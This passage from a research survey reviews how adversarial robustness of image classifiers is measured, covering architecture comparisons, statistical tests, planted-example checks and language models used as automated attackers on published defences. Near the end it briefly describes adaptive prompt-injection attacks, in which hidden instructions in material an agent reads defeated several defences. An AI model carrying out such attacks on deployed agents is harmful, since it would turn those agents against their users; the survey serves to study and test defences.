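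The team suggested that transformers rely less on fine detail, where much of an attack's effect lies. When it kept only the fine detail in PGD's changes at a budget of 0.01, ViT-B/16 retained 33.4% accuracy and the ResNet 3.3%. However, the team filtered the changes after PGD had found them, so they were not the most harmful fine-grained changes possible. The pattern also does not hold for every pair of models. In a similar test of fine-detail changes in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), a small transformer was more accurate than a ResNet-50 at a budget of 1/255 (77.1% versus 72.7%) but less accurate at 8/255 (11.1% versus 16.4%).

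### A comparison at equal size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared models that differed in size and training. They trained a transformer, DeiT-S, and a convolutional network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). DeiT-S had 22 million parameters and 76.8% clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 had 25 million parameters and 76.9% clean accuracy. AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 0.001 reduced accuracy to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50, a gap of only 4.3 points. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, both fell to zero.

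The team then trained both networks adversarially, using one attack step per picture to save time. DeiT-S normally trains with heavy data augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training pictures. Adding adversarial examples made the task too hard, and accuracy under five-step PGD was only about 4%. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this accuracy to about 44%. Exchanging the two networks' training recipes did not work. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but was 8.4 points less robust under 100-step PGD. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser (the rule for updating the weights).

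The transformer's activation function, GELU, did help the ResNet. GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU that multiplies each value x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, and earlier work had suggested that this jump weakens adversarial training.

| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
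| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks can match transformers if they adopt the transformers' training recipes. But an activation function is part of the network, so the experiment did find an architectural cause for the nine-point gap, although that cause was not attention. The training was also not fully matched, since each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation.

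Training did explain the gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet in another test, where the attacker pastes four textured patches onto a picture, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet kept 19.7%. Adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, raised the ResNet's accuracy to 49.1%.

Other attempts at equal training produced different results. *RobustART* (2021) aligned the training settings of many architectures and found transformers more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial changes but less robust to natural ones, such as camera noise. Bai and colleagues had found transformers no more robust to adversarial changes but clearly more robust to natural corruptions. A shared training recipe can suit one architecture better than another, so Shao and colleagues defended their use of models that the original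 designers had tuned separately.

### A recipe designed for adversarial training

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, asked whether transformers had done poorly because researchers had trained them with a recipe borrowed from ordinary training. They tried changes on a small transformer and 100 ImageNet classes, then used the best combination on all 1,000 classes. The new recipe raises the attack budget gradually over ten epochs, drops the heavy data augmentation, and uses ten times as much weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

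On the XCiT-S12 transformer, the gradual budget raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.70% to 29.36%, the lighter augmentation raised it to 38.78%, and the weight decay raised it to 41.78%. In ordinary training, the same recipe lowered clean accuracy from 80.53% to 78.96%. Using the best recipe for clean accuracy can therefore bias a comparison of robustness.

| Architecture | Type | Borrowed recipe | New recipe |
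|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | Transformer | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | Transformer | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Transformer layout without attention | 34.08% | 34.72% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | Training collapsed | 44.44% |

XCiT-S12 was less robust than the GELU ResNet-50 before the new training recipe (28.70% against 35.51%) and more robust after it (41.78%), while the ResNet-50 kept its older recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues credit the switch to transformers with a "drastic boost" in robustness, but their own table contradicts this. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size, had the best result of all when trained with a recipe developed on a transformer.

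The team also checked AutoAttack. Accuracy fell smoothly to about zero as the perturbation limit rose to 16/255. After the two APGD attacks, FAB succeeded on only one more image and Square Attack on none. The reported counts imply an accuracy of 46.88%, not 41.78%, so they may belong to a different model. Either way, these checks don't suggest gradient masking.

Weak attacks can also distort comparisons of model size, and one-step adversarial training would have ranked two XCiT models in the wrong order. With one-step training, the largest XCiT beat the medium one under ten-step PGD, by 52.22% to 51.50%, but lost under APGD with cross-entropy, by 46.14% to 47.58%. Training the largest model with two attack steps raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.78% to 47.60%, above the medium model's 45.24%.

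### Synthetic images and longer training

On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks called WideResNets led the rankings for years, partly because transformers tend to need more training data. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on 50 million synthetic images that an earlier team had used for WideResNets. They reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71.07% for the previous leader. Their detailed results show where the difference of 3.9 points came from:

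| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| RaWRN-70-16, previous leader | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

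ViT-L/2 led the previous best model by 1.1 points after 2,000 epochs of training and by 3.9 points after 10,000. A later WideResNet, also trained for 10,000 epochs and on more and better synthetic images, reached 73.71%, 1.2 points below ViT-L/2. The large transformer's advantage therefore looks real but much smaller than 3.9 points.

Training both networks for the same number of epochs takes different amounts of compute, because ViT-B/2 needs 21.85 billion operations per image and WRN-70-16 needs 38.81 billion. With the compute used to train WRN-70-16, the transformer could have trained for about 3,550 epochs instead of 2,000, but its 6,000-epoch run used about 1.7 times that much compute.

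Tuning could account for the small transformer's lead. Wu and colleagues tried five weights for the similarity term in the TRADES loss and compared the resulting accuracy on the test set. ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% with a weight of 3, but only 70.98% with a weight of 5, which earlier work had found best for WideResNets. The lower score is slightly below the previous leader's. The team ruled out its new optimiser as an explanation because it improved a smaller WideResNet by only 0.11 points.

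### The curvature of the activation function

If replacing ReLU can close a nine-point gap, the exact shape of the activation function deserves a test of its own. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply the function bends. One of their three families is

f(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx)).

Its second derivative, which measures the bend, is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. The function is close to a straight line when α is small and approaches ReLU as α grows. The other two families have maximum second derivatives of α/4 and α.

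The team adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 50. At the same α, the three families of activation functions gave different robust accuracies. When robust accuracy was plotted against the activation function's maximum second derivative, the three curves nearly coincided up to a second derivative of 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range on CIFAR-100, with a larger network, and with two other training methods. At a maximum second derivative of 7, the three families had 54.49% to 54.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.69% for GELU and 51.37% for ReLU.

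Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, but a consistent pattern across so many networks is harder to explain by luck than a single good result. The comparison with GELU is less fair, because they tuned their own functions but used GELU in its standard form, whose maximum second derivative is 0.8. GELU(9x)/9, with a maximum of about 7, would be a fairer comparison. Curvature also does not fully explain the differences in accuracy. ELU, an older function, has a slightly higher maximum than GELU, at 1.0, but its accuracy was only 43.11%.

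They suggest that too little curvature in the activation function makes the network nearly linear, while too much makes the loss change sharply when the weights change. They measured this sharpness in networks with ordinary training, so the link to adversarial training is indirect. The gain from smoothness also depends on the setting. Replacing ReLU with GELU added 9.1 points in Bai and colleagues' ImageNet experiment but 0.3 in this study.

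Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a separate activation function for each connection. To support a claim that such a network is robust, researchers would need to compare it with an ordinary network whose activation function had been tuned just as carefully.

### State-space models

State-space models read their input as a sequence and keep a running summary of it. At each step, the summary changes according to

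xₖ = Axₖ₋₁ + Buₖ,

where uₖ is the new input, xₖ is the summary, and A and B are learned. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) concludes that one such model, VMamba, is more robust than transformers. That claim needs the same controls as the early claims about transformers.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave five state space model variants the same number of layers, width and optimiser, and fed them CIFAR-10 images one pixel at a time. Only Mega has attention. Mamba computes parts of its update rule from the input.

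| Model | PGD training: PGD, 10 steps | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: PGD, 10 steps | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.19% | 30.90% | 36.00% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 37.31% | 31.65% | 37.44% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 31.49% | 28.89% | 31.34% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | 35.98% | 33.07% | 34.84% | 29.87% |
| Mega | 40.53% | 25.79% | 43.65% | 37.50% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that only attention substantially improves both clean and robust accuracy. Mega, which uses attention, ranks first under a ten-step PGD attack with either PGD training or TRADES. Under AutoAttack, it ranks first with TRADES but last with PGD training, so under this stronger attack the conclusion holds only for TRADES.

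After PGD training on MNIST, S4 had 53.26% accuracy on clean digits, 99.92% under ten-step PGD and 0.26% under AutoAttack. The network had apparently learned to recognise PGD's changes, much as Mądry and colleagues' networks had learned to recognise FGSM's. All five variants showed the same pattern, so ranking them by PGD accuracy would have been meaningless.

### A controlled comparison

A designer who wants to credit a new layer with added robustness can rule out most other explanations as follows:

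1. Train every network on the same pictures, including the same synthetic ones.
2. Match the number of parameters and the total training computation. If both can't be equal at once, report one comparison for each.
3. Give every architecture the same number of tuning trials, and let each keep its own best settings. Choose them on pictures outside the test set.
4. Train a version without the new layer, and another with an ordinary layer of similar size in its place. The second version shows whether any extra layer would have helped as much.
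5. Repeat the training several times with different random numbers.
6. Attack every network with the same losses, steps and restarts, then add an attack adapted to each architecture.

When two components change together, the designer needs to test every combination to separate their effects. Bai and colleagues tested a ResNet with ReLU, a ResNet with GELU and a transformer with GELU, but no transformer with ReLU. If the missing network had also lost about nine points, the activation function alone would explain the gap. If it had lost nothing, attention would seem to make a smooth activation unnecessary.

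Retraining a network with the new layer measures the layer's full effect, including its effect on the adversarial examples used in training. Adding the layer to an already trained network, as Amini and colleagues did with MeanSparse, isolates its effect at test time. The two experiments can give opposite results, so researchers should state which one supports their claim.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

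Even a perfectly controlled comparison uses a limited number of test pictures. At 73% robust accuracy on n = 10,000 pictures, one standard error is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 10,000) = 0.0044,

or 0.44 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±0.9 points. For the difference between two such networks tested on separate sets of pictures, the standard error is about 0.63 points. A lead of one point could then easily be chance.

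Researchers normally test both networks on the same pictures, which allows a more precise calculation. Many pictures are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these have no effect on the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If b pictures survive the attack on network A alone and c survive it on network B alone, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

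Suppose A has 73% robust accuracy and B has 72%. Both are right on 6,800 of the 10,000 pictures, A alone is right on 500, and B alone is right on 400. The difference is one point, and its paired standard error is √899/10,000, or 0.30 points. A's lead is more than three standard errors, compared with 1.6 in the unpaired calculation. Pairing helps less when the networks disagree on more pictures.

ViT-B/2's lead of 0.24 points over the previous leader on CIFAR-10 amounts to 24 pictures. This lead would be significant at the usual 95% level only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 150 pictures, which is unlikely for such different architectures. ViT-L/2's lead of 1.1 points at 2,000 epochs would be significant with up to about 3,100 disagreements. Readers need the results for each picture, as well as the totals, to check whether these leads are significant.

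### Variation between training runs

Both calculations treat the trained networks as fixed, so they estimate how the result would vary with different test images, but not with different training runs. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so running the same program again gives a different network. A paired test can therefore show that one trained transformer beats one trained WideResNet even if retraining both would reverse the ranking.

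If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of s between training runs, and the designer trains each architecture k times, this variation gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of s√(2/k). With s = 0.3 points, the standard error is 0.42 points for one run of each architecture and 0.19 for five. Extra runs do not reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of test images, because every run is tested on the same images.

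Because results vary between runs, designers who try more settings also tend to get a higher best score. If five settings are equally good and their results have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the five will on average be about 0.35 points above their true level. That is more than ViT-B/2's lead. Wu and colleagues give only one result for each setting.

Yu and colleagues explain that repeated adversarial training required too much compute, and a network like ViT-L/2 requires even more. A designer who can run only one full-size training can still train a smaller version several times to roughly estimate s.

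## Testing the evaluation itself: planted adversarial examples and automated attackers

When an attack fails on a new network, the designers can check that it succeeds on the undefended version, as the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends. This check detects an attack that fails on every network, but not one that works on ordinary networks and misses adversarial examples in the new one. To detect that problem, the designers need to test the attack on a network that has the same unusual layers and is known to have an adversarial example.

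Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues showed how to build such a network in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its tests to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reader could reject a robustness test without first breaking the defence.

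### Planting an adversarial example

The method keeps every layer of the defended network except the last, which it replaces with a new one for each test picture:

1. Draw 999 random points within the perturbation budget around the picture, and one point at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. The corner point is the planted example.
2. Run all these points and the original picture through the defended network, and record the values that reach the last layer.
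3. Train a new linear last layer with two outputs, so that the original and the 999 points get one label and the planted example gets the other. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the picture.
4. Move the border between the two labels until it lies 99.9% of the way from the nearest of the 999 points to the planted example. Rescale the weights so that the logits cover the same range as in the original network.
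5. Run the designers' own attack on the new network, starting from the original picture. It succeeds if it finds any point within the budget that gets the second label.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

A simplified case shows why a working gradient attack should pass easily while random guessing fails. Suppose the new layer scores a change by how closely it matches the planted one, with 1 for the planted change and 0 for no change. With 3,072 input numbers, a random point within the budget typically scores about 0.01 above or below 0, because the contributions from different input numbers mostly cancel. The gradient gives the right direction to change every input number, so FGSM reaches a score of 1 in one step.

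Real networks don't match this ideal exactly, so the team also measures how often random guessing finds an adversarial example. If random guessing often succeeds, the test is too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one. If the border is too close to the planted example, even a good attack may miss the example. The team recommends starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack fails the test if it never reaches that success rate, or reaches it only when random guessing does about as well.

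If a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, the planted example must be one the detector accepts. A second test reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an example the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, including thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. For eleven of them, the designers' original attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

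One was a training method by Sarkar and co-workers, who had reported 60.15% robust accuracy. Their attack found the planted example, or any other, only 4% of the time. The team traced this to a programming error. The network contained batch normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages collected during training, and the program kept updating those averages, and therefore changing the network, while the attack ran. Fixing the error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 1.0 and lowered robust accuracy to 1% or less.

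The other was a detector by Yang and co-workers. Their attack ignored the detector, so it scored 0.26 on the first test and 0.63 on the reversed one. A new attack, which also made the picture's internal features resemble those of an ordinary picture, scored 0.99 and lowered accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

In both cases the score revealed a problem before anyone had a successful attack, and it gave the team a target to work towards. But it does not directly measure how well an attack does on the real defence. Four of the stronger attacks that researchers had used to break the thirteen defences also scored below 0.95. A low score means that a better attack may exist, even if the current one already refutes the claim.

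### Flawed attacks that pass

Two of the thirteen original attacks passed the test although they overestimated robustness. One came from the evaluation of EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision. The attack worked, but the program set it to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the network had misclassified the clean picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test missed this error because the planted-example network labels every original picture correctly. Testers can avoid the problem by counting a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

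The other was a form of adversarial training by Zhang and Wang. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, even after the team raised the number of random points from 999 to 9,999, so passing the test meant little.

Passing the test also doesn't rule out flaws in the part of the network that the test replaces. DUCAT's dummy classes are in the last layer, so a new last layer with two ordinary outputs would remove them. AutoAttack might then find every planted example in the modified network and still stop at a harmless dummy class in the real one. Zimmermann and colleagues say that a tester should rebuild the kind of output stage the defence uses. For DUCAT, that would mean giving each of the two new classes a dummy partner. Some designs, such as classifiers based on generative models, may not allow any version of the test.

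The attack may also have to change, because the DLR loss can't run on a two-class network. Passing the test with a substitute loss doesn't show that the original attack works. An evaluation can also pass despite errors of the size seen with MeanSparse, where BPDA lowered accuracy by only two to three points. All thirteen defences in the study were eventually broken, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust network.

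### Faults in the run of an attack

Testers can't tell from a low score on planted examples what to repair. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for the cause in the attack's records, such as its gradients, its losses and the points it visits. They define six faults, each with a measurable sign and a repair.

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
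| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 points very close to the picture | EOT, averaging over random choices or nearby points |
| Discarded success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
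| Poor substitute | The example fools the substitute model but not the defended one | A better substitute, or a loss that covers the whole defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Some of these signs resemble the 2018 warning signs, but a program can check all six. The checks for the first two need only a few images and run before the main attack, which would be useless with a bad gradient. Pintor and colleagues say that the last two repairs are hard to automate, because the tester has to understand the defence to choose a new substitute or loss.

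The third fault is a programming mistake that the team found in the versions of PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries. These versions returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the network. On k-winners-take-all, this happened with 23 of 100 pictures. Returning the earlier points would have lowered the measured accuracy from 67% to 44% without changing the search.

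The table gives accuracy on 100 pictures before and after the repairs. For comparison, it includes APGD with two losses and no repairs.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
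| Detector based on local changes in the decision | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression and a layer that distorts gradients | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the seven defences, APGD with one of its two losses did about as well as the repaired attack. The repairs made a clear difference on the other three, where the loss was unstable or the defence was not differentiable. The team already knew how other researchers had broken most of these defences, so the results show that the signs lead to known repairs. The results are weaker evidence that the signs would help a tester repair an attack on an unfamiliar design.

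The k-winners-take-all result shows that the signs are still useful after an attack has been partly repaired. When the team averaged over 2,000 nearby points per step, accuracy fell to 9%, but two of the signs remained. The attack was indeed still too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced accuracy to almost zero with ten times as many points.

The signs can also raise false alarms. Neither an ordinary network nor an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy, triggered any of them. But when the team ran APGD on six more published robust models, its unlimited attack failed on some pictures for all six. For five of the models, it failed on two to five of the ten pictures tested. The team called all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack can get stuck when its changes have no size limit and still work well within 8/255, and on RobustBench, later attacks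 have rarely lowered AutoAttack's figures by much for networks made of familiar parts. A failed unlimited attack is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show how far the measured accuracy is from the true accuracy.

An evaluation can also be flawed without triggering any of the signs. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. MeanSparse, for example, would probably trigger none of the first four signs, because most of its gradient is intact and the loss changes little between nearby points.

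The same program works on audio. Pintor and colleagues trained a network to recognise four spoken words, attacked its spectrograms (which show the energy at each frequency over time), converted the results into sound and recomputed the spectrograms. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the program found no sign of a fault. LCANets++ solves a very similar task, so its designers could run these checks with few changes. They could also plant adversarial examples by replacing the network's last layer. If PGD then failed to find them, readers could infer nothing about robustness from its 56.7% result.

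### Language models as attackers

These two methods still need a person to design the better attack, though a program can do some of that work by trying many combinations. According to Pintor and colleagues, Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and co-workers, searches through different attacks, settings and losses for each defence. It beats AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. This kind of search can only combine parts that people have supplied, whereas a language model that can read and run code could in principle write new ones.

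*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can attack defences against adversarial examples on their own. The team started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. A simple classifier reduced these to about 10,000 on related topics, and GPT-4o reduced them to 1,652 possible defences. The team then chose 211 that were clearly defences, had public code and differed from one another. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, including k-winners-take-all, SODEF and Ensemble everything everywhere.

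The team added 24 exercises from a Google course on robustness testing. These also contain real defences, but their code was rewritten for the course to be short and easy to analyse.

For each defence, the attacker receives the source code, a working function that runs the network, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It may also receive the defence's paper, although in early experiments this did not help and sometimes made results worse. The attacker must return altered versions of the images, and the benchmark measures the defence's accuracy on them. A defence counts as broken if this accuracy is below half its accuracy on the original images.

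This threshold makes scores easy to compare, but a score of 100% is probably unattainable. For an attack on an adversarially trained network with 87% clean accuracy to count as a break, it would have to lower accuracy below 43.5%, and AutoAttack only lowers accuracy to about 44% on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. An attacker that found every adversarial example AutoAttack can find would still get no credit for such a network. But lowering accuracy from 90% to 44% counts as a break even if a better attack would reach zero.

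When the team simply gave a model the paper and the code and asked for an attack, none of the three models tested broke anything, even in eight attempts. Letting them run their programs and correct errors up to 30 times produced three breaks at most. The team then divided the task into four steps, with tools for running code and checking each result:

1. Write a function that takes a picture and returns the defended network's scores.
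2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Use its gradient for FGSM, to see whether the direction is useful.
4. Extend FGSM to an attack with many steps.

### Results from 2025

The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations each model completed each step for. The last column gives the average accuracy remaining after the attack, compared with 85.8% when the attacker returns the pictures unchanged.

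| Model | Runs the defence | Differentiable | FGSM works | Defence broken | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

(One caption in the paper credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine breaks instead of six.)

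Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 defences. In 20 of those cases it never got the defence to run in the required form, and in nine more it could not make the defence differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an old version of the software library. The models' programs kept calling functions that this version does not have. One program replaced a difficult gradient with the sum of the picture's pixels, which is nonzero but useless to an attack.

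On the teaching exercises, the two Claude models ranked in the opposite order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 (75%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 (54%). Success on clean code therefore does not reliably predict success on real research code, even when the underlying ideas are the same.

A later version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds results for Claude Opus 4, which broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. An ensemble of attackers broke 87% and 37%. No scores for models released in 2026 appear to be public. The project's page of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2025 figures are therefore out of date. Current models would probably score higher, since many of the failures were ordinary programming problems, but it is unclear by how much.

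### Could adaptive testing become routine?

One attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with o1, so a designer could afford many attempts before publishing.

Designers could also remove the most common cause of failure, which is difficulty getting the code to work. The language models often had this problem, as did the people who attacked the ICLR defences. Releasing a short, documented function that turns a picture into logits, together with the trained weights and a list of working library versions, would remove most of the difficulty. The real defences might then be about as easy to attack as the exercises.

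It is less certain that language models can supply the insight an adaptive attack needs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the accuracy of the benchmark's k-winners-take-all network from 85% to 2%, which may be a counterexample to Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. However, that group had already published a successful attack on the defence, and the model may have seen it during training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that such exposure inflated the scores much, because giving a model the published attack paper did not noticeably improve its results. Testing models on new defences that nobody has broken yet would give clearer evidence.

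Automated attackers are also used in related fields. *ARMOR++* (2026) uses a language model to tune and combine attacks on deepfake detectors. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, five defences had almost completely stopped a fixed set of hidden instructions. When an automated attacker adapted the instructions to each defence, attacks worked again against all of them except Progent. Fixed tests can therefore overestimate robustness in this field, as they can in image classification, and an automated attacker can expose some of these overestimates with little effort.

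### When an automated attack fails

The danger is that designers will report an automated attacker's failure as evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the attacker breaks defences that can be broken. If 80 of 100 new defences are breakable and the attacker breaks 30% of those, or 24, it fails on 76 defences, of which 56 are breakable. A failed attack then lowers the chance that a defence is breakable only from 80% to 74%. If the attacker could break 95% of breakable defences, a failure would lower the chance to 17%.

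Some failed attacks in the benchmark make defences look more robust than they are. On Ensemble everything everywhere, six automated attackers produced only one usable result, which left accuracy at 83.7%, compared with 85.2% on clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of their own versions of that defence to 11%. On SODEF, the best automated attack left accuracy at 90.9%, while Croce, Gowal and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 52.2%. The networks are not identical, but differences this large mainly reflect weak automated attacks.

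A designer who reports a failed automated attack should therefore say how far it got. If the program never produced a working gradient, the defence is untested and has no robust accuracy to report. If the attack did run, the designer can test it on planted examples to see whether it can find adversarial examples on this network, and can check its records for the six faults. An automated attacker could do both checks and keep revising the attack until it passes. A separate program would need to verify the results, because a language model can appear to complete a step without achieving its purpose, as it did with the false gradient made from a sum of pixels.

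*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, handles a weak attack more carefully. Its designers found that AutoDojo, run with one recent language model, hardly improved on the original attacks. They left the result out of their adaptive tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defence, and noted that other attack strategies might do better.
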